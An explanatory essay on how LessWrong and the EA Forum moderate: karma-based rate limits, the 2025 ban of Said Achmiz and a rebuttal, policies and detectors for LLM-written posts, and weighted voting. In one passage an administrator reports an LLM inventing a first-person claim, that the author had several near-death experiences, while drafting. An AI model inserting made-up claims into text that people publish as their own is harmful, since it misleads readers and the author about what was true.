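Suppose Dana joins LessWrong, and a moderator approves Dana's first comment, which ends up with a score of −2. Dana can now write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks. This limit has no minimum number of downvoters, so a single reader can trigger it. Arnold likened it to getting caught in a spam filter and apologized in advance to people who had written in good faith. The next day Dana writes a better comment that earns 8 points, which raises Dana's total to 6, high enough to escape both limits on new users.

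A year later Dana has 60 points. Dana writes about narrow subjects on which few people vote, so the last 19 comments have earned only 4 points in total, and three people have downvoted at least one of them. Dana then makes a technical claim in an argument, and the opponent gives it a strong downvote, worth 6 points in this example. Dana's recent karma drops from 4 to −2 and the number of downvoters rises to four, so Dana can write no more than one comment an hour and three a day.

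Dana replies anyway, and the opponent strongly downvotes the reply too. Assuming the oldest comment, which now drops out of the last 20, had no votes, Dana's recent karma is now −8 and the limit becomes one comment a day. Only the opponent has voted on the two new comments. If nobody had ever downvoted Dana before, the same two votes would have triggered only the limit of three comments a day.

Waiting doesn't remove this limit, because the software counts the last 20 items regardless of age. Dana can earn the points back with popular comments, or write 20 comments that nobody votes on, which pushes both downvoted ones out of the calculation. Writing those 20 comments could take up to 20 days, but the limit might lift sooner if older comments drop out first and reduce the number of downvoters counted.

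A user who had been limited described this flaw, and Arnold conceded it. He said that people who write a lot collect downvoters even if readers mostly like their work, so they may already have met the threshold when one person casts a strong downvote. He suggested asking people who downvote a comment whether they also think its author should be limited, and counting only those who say yes. The limited user thought this would be annoying, and doubted that voters would answer objectively or look at enough of someone's history to judge. The limits published in January 2025 still relied on ordinary downvoters.

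The flaw matters much less to popular writers. One reader considered someone whose comments average 2 points each. Eighteen of these add up to 36, so two bad comments would have to lose 37 points between them before recent karma reached −1. Dana's previous 19 comments had earned only 4 points, so one vote was enough to bring the total that low. The system therefore gives the least protection to people whose subjects attract few votes, although their comments aren't necessarily worse.

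### Do the limits filter out dissent?

Arnold wrote that he would be quite worried if people were often downvoted merely for disagreeing with LessWrong's consensus. He admitted that it happened sometimes, but thought something else was usually going on, and sorted comments and posts into four groups:

| | Supports the consensus | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Usually somewhat upvoted, or heavily if funny or moving | Usually somewhat downvoted, or heavily if rude |
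| High quality | Usually well upvoted | Usually heavily upvoted |

Arnold gave two examples of successful criticism. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the organization that later became MIRI. His post was the most upvoted on the site for a long time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed many of Yudkowsky's claims. Arnold saw this post as something of a successor to Karnofsky's. He said that people who complain about downvotes have mostly argued badly or repeated old points without addressing the usual answers.

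These examples show that LessWrong's users can reward serious criticism of views that many of them hold. But both critics were already well known in the field and wrote long, careful posts, so the examples don't show whether users would also reward a short critical comment from a stranger.

The grid also contains a double standard, as Arnold partly acknowledged. Weak comments that agree with the consensus gain karma and equally weak ones that disagree lose it, so the automatic limits eventually slow down only the writers who disagree. Arnold accepted that people could fairly ask whether weak agreement should be upvoted, but he basically trusted karma to distinguish what the site should have less of from what was at least plausibly good. However, voters who share the consensus also judge the arguments against it, so a good argument they misjudged would have the same low karma as a bad one.

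Some evidence suggests that LessWrong's moderators were not simply filtering users by their views. In April 2024, just after moderators had manually limited a group of users, one of those users went through the histories of more than a dozen others, expecting to find that the moderators were targeting people who doubted AI risk. Many of the limited users were in fact worried about it. The check was informal and the user had a grievance, but the result is more convincing because it went against what the user expected.

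The complaints about technical claims are more troubling. The user whose complaint led Arnold to concede the flaw believed they had made a straightforward factual point and been downvoted out of ignorance. Arnold reviewed their recent comments and said the system probably shouldn't have been limiting that user. He saw no easy solution, because cranks also make technical-looking claims, and having many cranks around drives away people who do real work. He thought the system should tolerate some mistakes of this kind, but granted that someone could reasonably consider even one too many.

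This user also offered other commenters some sarcastic advice:

- Don't reply to a bad comment on your post. Strongly downvote it and move on, because its author could do the same to your reply.
- Avoid comments that nobody will vote on, since they push your upvoted ones out of the last 20.
- Don't state a fact unless enough readers already know it. They will mark it as wrong, and lost karma will follow.
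- If you do get limited, use up your allowance on comments that nobody will vote on, so that the downvoted ones drop out sooner.

LessWrong has a separate vote for agreement, which doesn't count toward the karma limits. The user claimed that people who see a comment with a low agreement score then lower its karma too, which would be a form of herding. If so, separating the two votes protects unpopular claims less than it appears to.

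Arnold had noticed the incentive to write forgettable comments, but wanted to see whether it became a problem before fixing it. He warned that moderators could manually impose harsher limits on anyone who tried to game the system. Someone else said their friends had gone back and upvoted years of their posts, and Arnold replied that this might basically be voter fraud.

Other users had practical complaints. One whose last 20 comments went back months thought it was absurd to be told to slow down. Another had waited seven days to post a reply, blamed a single downvoter, and was thinking of leaving the site. A member of the LessWrong team found no sign that a single downvoter was responsible, but was surprised at how quickly the limit had taken effect and thought it was "quite bad" to impose such a harsh limit after a single exchange.

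A moderator had the impression that the automatic limits affected very few people. Someone pointed out in reply that a rule that affects few users can still discourage many others.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

The argument over Said Achmiz is about a different kind of deterrence. He had commented on LessWrong since 2010, and often asked authors to define a term or give an example, then told them why the answer didn't satisfy him. He also built two widely used sites, one for reading LessWrong and one for reading its founding essays. On August 22, 2025, Habryka banned him for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

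Habryka had often asked people what they thought of LessWrong's culture. More than half the time, they said either that it was a rare place that forced people to get their arguments in order or that it was an unrewarding place where commenters tore apart some minor point and sneered at the author. When he asked what had given them these impressions, they often mentioned Achmiz's comments. Habryka thought both descriptions were right. He agreed that Achmiz helped keep the site from becoming a place where everyone praised everyone else, but he worried more that it would become one where people could only tear things down.

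In the typical exchange he described, Achmiz posts a question or a short criticism that seems to imply the author has been negligent. The author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it and later ones as inadequate. When someone objects to the implied judgement, Achmiz denies making one and says he is only discussing the subject. The author gives up, feels that a lot of people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

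Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. A critic can also leave at any point, while readers expect the author to stay. He argued that one person asking enough questions could wear down almost any author, however good the post was. Because each question could pass for simple curiosity, it was very hard to show a pattern.

### Why votes did not solve it

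According to Habryka, downvotes failed because fewer people vote as a discussion goes on. Achmiz's first comment would usually gain karma, since people rarely downvote a question. About three replies later, almost all the remaining voters were moderators or members of a small group of very active users with a strong interest in his comments. If the moderators didn't vote, the scores on Achmiz's replies rose and those on the post author's replies fell, which the author took for the opinion of the whole site. When moderators did vote, the scores swung wildly because everyone involved had powerful votes.

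This mechanism is plausible, but Habryka wrote that he wasn't confident it was really what was happening. Votes on LessWrong are anonymous even to administrators, who look at them only when they investigate serious abuse. The site could publish the average number of voters at each level of a discussion, which would test part of the claim without identifying anyone.

Habryka didn't think authors could ignore Achmiz. In 2020 Achmiz had written that authors were always obliged to respond to simple requests for clarification, and that readers should take silence as a sign of ignorance. Most users disagreed, but a new author would see only an upvoted question and feel some pressure to answer it.

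The moderators had tried milder measures. About seven or eight years before the ban, they warned Achmiz, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. They also encouraged authors to block him from their own posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz then accused authors who blocked him of bad faith and called for others to think less of them. His behavior improved for a few months after the 2023 limit but then reverted. Habryka had spent around a hundred hours on the problem almost every year since he took over the site.

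He considered recruiting a panel of judges but decided against it, because good judges would be expensive and committees rarely take responsibility for the result. He preferred to make the decision himself and be the person users could argue with. The only further appeal was to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, to replace him. He gave Achmiz two weeks to reply under one comment and offered to append a statement from Achmiz to the post.

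### The rebuttal of May 2026

In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a post of about 18,000 words, Davis argued that the ban contradicted values Habryka had endorsed when announcing it. Habryka banned Achmiz largely because of how Achmiz's criticism made authors feel, but he had written in the announcement that people don't own their reputations, that others are free to judge them, and that the site wouldn't accommodate people just because criticism hurt them.

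Davis also thought that Habryka's two descriptions of LessWrong couldn't be separated. In Davis's view, a site can force people to get their arguments in order only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including things the author considers minor. Davis thought it significant that the unhappy users Habryka described hadn't said the critics were mistaken. One reply to Davis distinguished two kinds of correction that the argument tends to conflate. Pointing out a wrong number in a proof is helpful even if the proof still holds, but when someone says they need to fill the car with gas, it doesn't help to reply that the gas goes in the tank.

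Both sides discussed an exchange about a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, on how to explain things well, with yeast as an example. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." He later disputed Hoffman's claim that a reader could make hard cider from the explanation, and pointed to instructions saying that simple methods gave poor results. Habryka thought this showed how Achmiz wore authors down with vague disapproval. Davis thought the objection was relevant, and complained that Habryka never considered whether Achmiz was right about the cider. Habryka had also written that Achmiz refused to do much thinking in the rest of that discussion, although at the time Habryka had praised one of Achmiz's longer comments there as great.

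Davis's evidence about authors is the most useful part of the rebuttal because readers can check it. Habryka had claimed that many top authors gave Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post, and in an earlier discussion he had named several, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Davis asked Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019, and Alexander later said that he didn't remember this but basically trusted Habryka. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive" once he understood that the bluntness was deliberate.

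Davis found five authors who had complained publicly about Achmiz. One of them, Duncan Sabien, had kept a post off LessWrong because of him. Two of the others had doubts about a site-wide ban or thought that letting authors block him was a good solution. The public record therefore shows that several productive authors disliked Achmiz's comments, but it doesn't establish that he drove many of them away. It could miss authors who left quietly or complained only in private. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors. Davis answered that one would expect to find such complaints if Achmiz really threatened the site.

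### Could authors have protected themselves?

The strongest practical objection to the ban is that authors with enough karma could already block individual users from their own posts. Since 2018, users have needed 50 karma to do this on their personal blog posts, and they need 2,000 to do it on posts that moderators have put on the front page. Eight users had blocked Achmiz. Davis thought users who disliked Achmiz's questions could avoid them, while everyone else could still read them.

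Habryka had objected that Achmiz criticized people who blocked him, which made others reluctant to block him. Davis went through those comments and thought they were all reasonable. In several, Achmiz explained that he could no longer reply to a discussion or answered something said about him. Davis also quoted a 2023 comment in which Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore him if they thought a comment was bad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected an answer to everything.

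An author with fewer than 2,000 karma can't block anyone from commenting on their front-page posts. This leaves newer writers with the least protection, although they are the most likely to assume that one persistent critic speaks for the whole site. Lowering the threshold might have helped them without removing Achmiz from everyone else's posts, but it would also have made it easier for weak authors to exclude good critics.

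The moderators limited some dissent about the ban but not all of it. A user called Sting posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, which reached 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under his announcement. He had spent more than 60 hours on that announcement so that he wouldn't have to argue the case repeatedly, and he expected a better discussion where readers could see the background. Davis looked for other cases in which moderators had unlisted an established user's personal post over the author's objections and found none. He thought the moderators' convenience didn't justify making criticism of them harder to find. Davis's own post did appear on LessWrong, where users, including people connected with running the site, argued with it at length.

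Habryka and Davis both worry about contributions that never appear. Habryka fears losing posts by authors who don't want to face another round of questions, and Davis fears losing criticism from people who see what happened to Achmiz. One reader who replied to Davis said LessWrong had become less valuable to them over the past year, though they weren't sure how much of this was due to the ban. Another said they rarely took part in a different community any more because Achmiz was active there. These replies make both fears believable but can't show which loss is larger.

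### The missing comparison

No published study compares users whom LessWrong limited or rejected with similar users whom it didn't. In April 2024 the moderators said they hadn't written up any results on rate limits. Their impression was that the effect had been fairly small, and they found it hard to separate from other changes.

The fixed thresholds would make such a study possible. A newcomer with a karma total of 0 can write three comments a day, while one with −1 can write only one, and often a single vote makes the difference. Researchers could compare how many people on each side of that line were still posting three months later, and how readers received their work. They would have to check that the groups were otherwise alike, since people may react to a negative score even without a limit. A blind review of comments by limited and unlimited users, like the review suggested for the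 Alignment Forum, could help show whether the limits filter dissent.

First-post review has no such threshold, but moderators often disagree about borderline posts. If LessWrong randomly accepted some of these, it could learn how often its rejections are mistaken and whether rejected authors would have gone on to write something better. The effects of the Achmiz ban would be much harder to isolate, because the ban involved one unusual person and the site was also changing in other ways.

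## Rules on machine-written posts at LessWrong and the EA Forum

Writing a first post for LessWrong used to take hours, which deterred some posts that moderators would otherwise have had to reject. Few people spend that long on an essay they don't believe in, so a long, orderly post was at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the subject. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such a post in a minute, but a moderator still needs several minutes to read it.

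More weak posts therefore arrive, as in the invented forum whose submissions rose tenfold, and they become harder to tell from good ones. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), the forum's moderators describe posts that look worth reading but turn out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas and a lot of padding. The invented forum's moderators passed 80% of good posts and 10% of weak ones. If polished prose halved the gap between their average impressions of good and weak posts, and they still passed 10% of the weak ones, they would pass only about 41% of the good ones, even if the number of submissions stayed the same.

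In the discussion under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in 2025, a moderator reported four or five LLM-written submissions a day and called them "very evidently much worse" than the others. Moderators tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user and relied on style to spot LLM writing, though spotting it was already getting harder. Raymond Arnold thought some of these posts were about as good as the bottom quarter of what LessWrong published. But the site let that quarter in only because checking it properly would take too long. He guessed that LLM posts would have to match at least the top half of the site's writing, and perhaps the top quarter, to be worth having.

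### From a style rule to a detector

The March 2025 policy let established users draft with an LLM if they added significant value, vouched for the whole result and left out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. They had to spend at least one minute per 50 words. For a 2,000-word post that is 40 minutes, long enough to read it five times at a typical speed of about 250 words a minute. They also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". Unedited output could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, provided the post made sense without it.

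The time requirement restored some of the effort that LLMs had removed, but moderators could hardly check it. The style requirement mattered more. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, published in March 2026, the moderators admitted that the style requirement had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

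LessWrong's new rule defines "LLM output" as anything an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it, and anything a person wrote that an LLM substantially edited. Authors must put all of it in blocks that name the model. Software scores the rest of the post for signs of LLM writing and automatically rejects the post if the score is above a threshold. LessWrong already did this for new users and now does it for established users too. The moderators also lowered the threshold, but didn't say what it was. The blocks are of little use to newcomers, because a first post that is mostly LLM output is still unlikely to pass review.

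The rule still allows authors to use LLMs in many ways:

- They can have an LLM find facts, examples and arguments, as long as they write these up themselves.
- They can ask for criticism and make the changes by hand, or follow suggestions to move sections around.
- They can accept light edits to a few scattered sentences, but an LLM may not rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs.
- They can dictate a post and have an LLM transcribe it, if it then edits the transcript only lightly.
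- They can publish code that an LLM wrote.

Authors may also adopt a term that an LLM suggested, but not whole phrases. AI agents normally need a human co-author. Under a 2025 exception that still applies, an agent may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has thought through why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

### Why the moderators treat a post as testimony

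The moderators' main argument for the new rule applies even to well-written LLM text. It draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the user TsviBT. TsviBT argues that readers care about words largely because of the thinking that produced them, and that LLM text had no such thinking behind it as of 2025, so people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it.

The moderators think their argument holds without the claim about LLMs, which many people would dispute, because the named author still didn't produce the words. They compare this to plagiarism, which is bad partly because it misleads readers about what an author believes. A reader might ask why an author is so confident about a claim and learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident at all. LLM editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifiers or swapping words in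 ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing.

In the 2025 discussion, an administrator who often drafts with LLMs described asking a model to continue an argument about near-death experiences. The output included a made-up claim that the administrator had been through more than five of them. The administrator said smaller inventions of this kind happened "all the time" and were easy to miss.

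The argument is most convincing for things readers can't check, such as how much a result surprised the author. It is less convincing for a proof or a calculation, which readers can check regardless of who wrote it. One user pointed out that people also write sentences they later realize they didn't mean, but another replied that LLM writing makes this much worse. Publishing a sentence implies that someone thought it was worth other people's time, and one moderator cared more about that than about false first-person statements. arXiv also holds authors responsible for what they submit and penalizes them for LLM text they haven't checked.

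### Neel Nanda's posts scored zero

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, listed four of his widely read posts that he believed the new rule would have required him to label, including one on how to become an interpretability researcher. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose and then edits it. He expected readers to take an LLM block as a sign that they could skip the text. He said that if the rule had applied when he wrote those posts, he would have broken it or published them on a personal blog.

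Nanda proposed letting authors instead declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and said that even some high-karma users had got it wrong. But the moderators also told Nanda that his four posts were fine. All had scored 0.0 on the site's detector, and none looked like LLM writing to the moderators. One moderator said they hadn't thought of dictation when they wrote the policy. Nanda suggested rewording it to cover text "written or dictated by a human", and the moderator thought that was reasonable. Authors who are unsure can message the moderators before publishing to ask for permission to leave out the blocks.

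This solved Nanda's problem, but it also showed that the rule in practice differs from the written one. A score of zero means that a post doesn't read like typical LLM output, but it doesn't show whether the author believes what the post says, which is what the testimony argument is about. Anyone who reads only the announcement will probably be stricter with themselves than the moderators would be. Nanda could object publicly and get an answer from the people who run the site, but a newcomer who works the same way might not post at all.

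Other users wanted the moderators to judge posts by their content, regardless of origin. One, who hoped that LLMs would soon do useful alignment research, complained that people would have to produce good work and then persuade readers to look at it despite the label. A moderator replied that the models of the time couldn't do such research without an expert closely involved, and that the expert could write up the result or vouch for it. The moderator added that if models became able to do it alone, the site would have to rethink much more than this policy. This reply depends on what models could do in early 2026, so it gets weaker as they improve. A more durable argument, which a moderator made in 2025, is that readers can generate LLM text themselves, with prompts suited to what they want to know, whereas human writing is comparatively scarce.

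A non-native English speaker who used LLMs to check grammar and technical terms also objected to the 2025 policy. They said the ideas were entirely their own, but they couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI writing. A moderator found this sad but refused to make an exception, because the already overloaded team couldn't investigate who had a good reason to use an LLM. Another non-native speaker didn't share the complaint and asked the first to speak only for themselves. The 2026 rule explicitly allows light editing, so it should permit grammar checks if the detector doesn't reject the result.

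### Twelve rejections in six months

The user who hoped for automated alignment research also argued that LLM posts were a small problem. This user searched LessWrong's list of rejected posts and found that moderators had manually rejected about 12 for LLM writing in six months. That is about two a month, equal to about 0.4% of the 507 posts the site accepted in February 2026. The user thought it might be worth letting LLM posts grow to as much as 10% of the total to see what they had to offer.

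But software makes most of the rejections, as the user acknowledged. The 12 posts are only those that a moderator had to handle by hand, so they are a poor measure of how many LLM-written posts were submitted. If LessWrong was still receiving the four or five a day that a moderator reported in 2025, it would have received 112 to 140 in February, or about one for every four posts it accepted. This estimate is crude, since the daily figure was a year old and some of those posts may have got through or been rejected for other reasons.

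The February figure also predates the lower threshold and the automatic rejection of established users' posts. Even a complete count of rejections wouldn't show how many of the rejected posts were good.

### The EA Forum labels posts instead

Tremlett and Francis published the EA Forum's policy on LLM text on 7 May 2026. It required authors to put a disclosure at the top of any post with substantial LLM writing. The moderators would also move more weak posts off the front page and onto the author's personal blog section, where fewer people would see them. They expected this to affect LLM-written posts more often, because those were usually worse. They had considered banning LLM text, but rejected this because it would hurt writers who find LLMs helpful. They also decided against leaving it to voters, who would waste time on posts that looked better than they were.

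The EA Forum's disclosure rule lasted less than two months. Some people who had used an LLM only for research, or not at all, added notices they didn't need. Others began low-effort generated posts by claiming that they had edited them substantially and endorsed the contents. This partly supports the LessWrong moderator who doubted that authors could be trusted to make such declarations. Since 3 July the EA Forum has run every post through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and labelled those with high enough scores as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little LLM text would get no label. Authors can dispute a label by email or by reporting their own post.

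| | LessWrong since March 2026 | EA Forum, May to July 2026 | EA Forum since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must do with LLM text | Put it in a block that names the model | Disclose it at the top of the post | Nothing |
| What a high detector score leads to | Automatic rejection, if the text is outside a block | A check by moderators on whether the author should have disclosed it | A label that readers can see |
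| What happens to a weak, wholly generated post | Usually rejected if the author is new | Often moved off the front page | Often moved off the front page |

The EA Forum also judges LLM use partly by its results. Its policy recommends developing a post with an LLM over several rounds if "It turns out good", and discourages having an LLM write up a list of bullet points if "The post is bad." This is closer to judging content regardless of its origin, but authors can't know in advance how their post will be judged.

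Users disagreed about what readers should be told about how a post was written. One wanted a public space with variety in how people write, and thought everyone had a right to know whose words they were reading. Another compared AI drafting to the common practice of a senior researcher talking through an idea and a junior colleague writing it up. A third thought that text, unlike food, doesn't need a list of ingredients, because people can judge it by reading it. But reading takes time, and the labels are mainly meant to save readers' time.

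Some users thought labels weren't enough. The daily reader who had complained about machine-written posts wanted the forum to delete wholly generated ones, or at least show the label on the page that lists new posts, so that people could skip them without opening them. Another user thought karma would solve the problem, because a post that is hard to assess gets few votes and so few readers. But people have to read new posts before karma can sort them, and those readers were the ones losing patience. The head of the team that runs the forum doubted that a simple ban would work, and pointed to a good post that two people had written by speaking their detailed thoughts into an LLM. Without the LLM, they might never have written it. The longtime member who felt deterred by the complaint worked more than 60 hours a week, and said the choice was often between drafting with a chatbot and not posting.

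### How often are detectors wrong?

LessWrong wrongly rejects a good human-written post if a detector flags it. Early detectors often flagged human writing, especially by people writing in their second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth graders.

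The best commercial detectors now do far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a summary of the study. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages of fiction, blogging and science written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The passages were all by well-known writers, however, and newcomers' prose may be different. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

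At that rate, a forum with 507 human-written posts a month would wrongly flag about one every 20 months. At 0.5%, it would wrongly flag two or three a month. LessWrong's moderators mention Pangram but haven't published their threshold or error rate, so it is hard to say which figure is closer for LessWrong. A lower threshold catches more LLM writing but also flags more human writing.

There is also better evidence now on how often detectors wrongly flag non-native writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three years before applicants could use ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that GPTZero made more mistakes with international applicants or people who had taken an English test. This result doesn't extend to every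 detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT, and false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the detectors. Pangram and GPTZero were not among the 13. A forum that chose a free tool without testing it could reject most of its non-native writers.

Relying on people's judgement instead would probably not be fairer. Isley and colleagues also asked admissions staff to guess which essays were AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, staff would have picked the right one about 70% of the time, assuming GPTZero's labels were correct. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the analysis controlled for measured quality and whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. LessWrong's moderators have had much more practice, but nobody seems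 to have tested them in this way. The lower marks also suggest that a post wrongly labelled as AI-written on the EA Forum could get fewer readers and votes, even though it stays up.

Automated detection is now more likely to hurt people who have their own ideas and let an LLM polish the wording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged. After an LLM rewrote them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The LLM could change more than grammar, so many of its edits may have been heavier than LessWrong allows, and the study covered abstracts, not forum posts. LessWrong's moderators say of substantial editing, "We'll know it when we see it", but the site's software can reject a post before a moderator reviews it.

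## How weighted votes rank posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Once a post gets past the moderators and the detector, how many people read it depends largely on votes, and some people's votes count for much more than others'. The EA Forum runs on LessWrong's software, so the two sites rank posts in much the same way.

### What a vote is worth

Users click once for an ordinary vote and hold the button down for a strong vote. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists what each is worth, which depends on the voter's own karma, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same numbers. These are some of the steps:

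| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A brand-new user's strong vote is worth no more than an ordinary vote. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that voting power rises quickly at first and then levels off, because each extra point takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before. Most long-term LessWrong users have strong votes worth 8 or 9 points.

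Neither site limits how many strong votes a user can cast. A user with 100 karma who always strong-votes, by holding the button down, casts 3 points per vote, more than the 2 points a user with 10,000 karma casts with a normal click. The *LessWrong FAQ* forbids mass voting and voting from extra accounts, but acknowledges that mass downvoting is hard to distinguish from legitimately downvoting a lot. Otherwise the system relies on users to restrain themselves. Two LessWrong users said they had used strong votes less as their own became more powerful. One said that most comments score between 0 and 10, so adding 10 points to one felt huge.

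Comments also have an agreement vote, which LessWrong introduced in 2022 and the EA Forum copied about two months later. It lets readers mark a comment as wrong but worth reading, and it doesn't affect the author's karma or the order of comments. The developers built it for comments, so someone who finds a post well argued but mistaken may have to express both opinions in one vote.

### How the front page orders posts

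LessWrong took its ranking formula from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives it as:

score = karma / (age + b)ᵃ

The number *b* stops brand-new posts from getting enormous scores, and *a* determines how quickly older posts sink. LessWrong's team gives the formula without its values for *a* and *b*. On Hacker News, *b* was 2 hours and *a* was 1.8, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). With those values, a day-old post needs about 49 times as much karma as an hour-old one to rank equally. Hacker News also shrinks large vote totals before it divides by age, which LessWrong's version doesn't do.

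Staff decisions affect the ranking too. LessWrong's moderators classify each post as a frontpage post or a personal blog post, and readers see only frontpage posts unless they change a setting. By default, posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling are ranked as if they had 10 extra karma. *LW Filter Tags* attributes this change to the growing volume of posts about AI. The bonus doubles the score of a post with 10 karma but adds only 5% to the score of a post with 200, so it mostly helps posts with few votes. The moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

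LessWrong's team liked how simple and predictable the formula was, but disliked its bias toward new posts. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth*, which announced a trial of automatic recommendations in 2024, says the most important posts for a new user are extremely unlikely to all date from the last week or two. In early tests, people clicked on recommended posts 20% to 30% more often than on posts in the usual list. But the software got those extra clicks by favoring clickbait, such as a post called "If you weren't such an idiot...".

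Votes didn't solve the problem, because people voted on the clickbait at least as much as on other posts. The team instead had the software draw half its recommendations from posts more than a year old, which reduced clicks but improved the selection. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the team then gave people with accounts a default list of half recommendations and half recent posts. The ordinary formula still chose the recent posts.

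### Three strong votes against ten newcomers

Suppose two posts go up at the same moment. Three users with 10,000 karma each give strong upvotes to a post on decision theory. Ten newcomers with 5 karma each upvote a post on hospital triage. Leaving aside the authors' own votes and any bonus, and borrowing the Hacker News values, the formula gives these scores:

| Post | Karma | Score after 6 hours | Score after 24 hours |
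|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 × 9 = 27 | 27 / 8¹·⁸ = 0.64 | 27 / 26¹·⁸ = 0.077 |
| Hospital triage | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 / 8¹·⁸ = 0.24 | 10 / 26¹·⁸ = 0.028 |

The decision theory post ranks higher than the triage post throughout, although fewer than a third as many people voted for it. After six hours, an hour-old post with 3 karma would score 0.42 and appear between them. If nobody else votes, the decision theory post takes about 12 hours to sink to the score the triage post had after 6. It therefore spends longer where people can see it and vote for it.

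Small changes in how people vote can reverse the result:

| How people vote | Decision theory | Hospital triage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone casts an ordinary vote | 6 | 10 |
| Everyone casts a strong vote, and the ten have 10 karma each | 27 | 20 |
| Everyone casts a strong vote, and the ten have 100 karma each | 27 | 30 |
| Every vote counts as one | 3 | 10 |

The long-standing users win only by using strong votes, which they cast by holding the button down. If they had cast normal votes, the newcomers would have outvoted them. Ten people with 100 karma each, which a few well-received posts can earn, would also have beaten them. The outcome therefore depends on who feels strongly enough to cast a strong vote, as well as on who has been around longest.

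### The case for unequal votes, and against

The FAQ's reason for weighting votes is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. Weighting protects the ranking from spam and sudden influxes of new users. If a link on social media brings 50 new users to LessWrong and they all downvote the same post, the post loses at most 50 points, which six long-standing users can restore with strong upvotes. LessWrong also protects the ranking by requiring a minimum karma to vote.

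When EA Forum users debated whether voting power should rise with karma, one defender of the system said it helped make moderation there sustainable. This user usually agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero, and thought people with a lot of karma tended to have good taste in posts. Another user accepted that votes did some of the moderators' work, but asked for evidence that steep weights did it better than gentler ones, and there seems to be none.

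*Revisiting the karma system* argues the opposite, that concentrated karma makes groupthink worse because a fairly small number of people can influence which discussions get the most attention. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts on the EA Forum but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, and thought this was far too much compared with a beginner's. The author was mainly concerned with top-level posts, but one or two strong votes can also stand out on comments, which get much less attention. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* similarly complains that small early differences snowball and that a post with several authors starts ahead.

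One newcomer to the EA Forum waited about three days for a moderator to approve a first post. It got an upvote and a second post got a few more, but the first was then downvoted until the newcomer's total was negative. Nobody had commented. The newcomer felt attacked and asked whether the forum was cliquey. Another user guessed that the posts weren't relevant enough, or that readers disliked their partly AI-written style. The newcomer couldn't tell from the score which guess was right, if either, or whether one person or several had objected.

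Defenders of weighted voting usually answer the charge of groupthink by pointing out that voting power levels off as karma rises. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 karma adds only 3 points to a strong vote, so this is a good answer to the fear that a few celebrities will run the site. It is a weaker answer for newcomers, because voting power rises fastest at low karma, and someone with 1,000 karma already has six times a newcomer's voting power.

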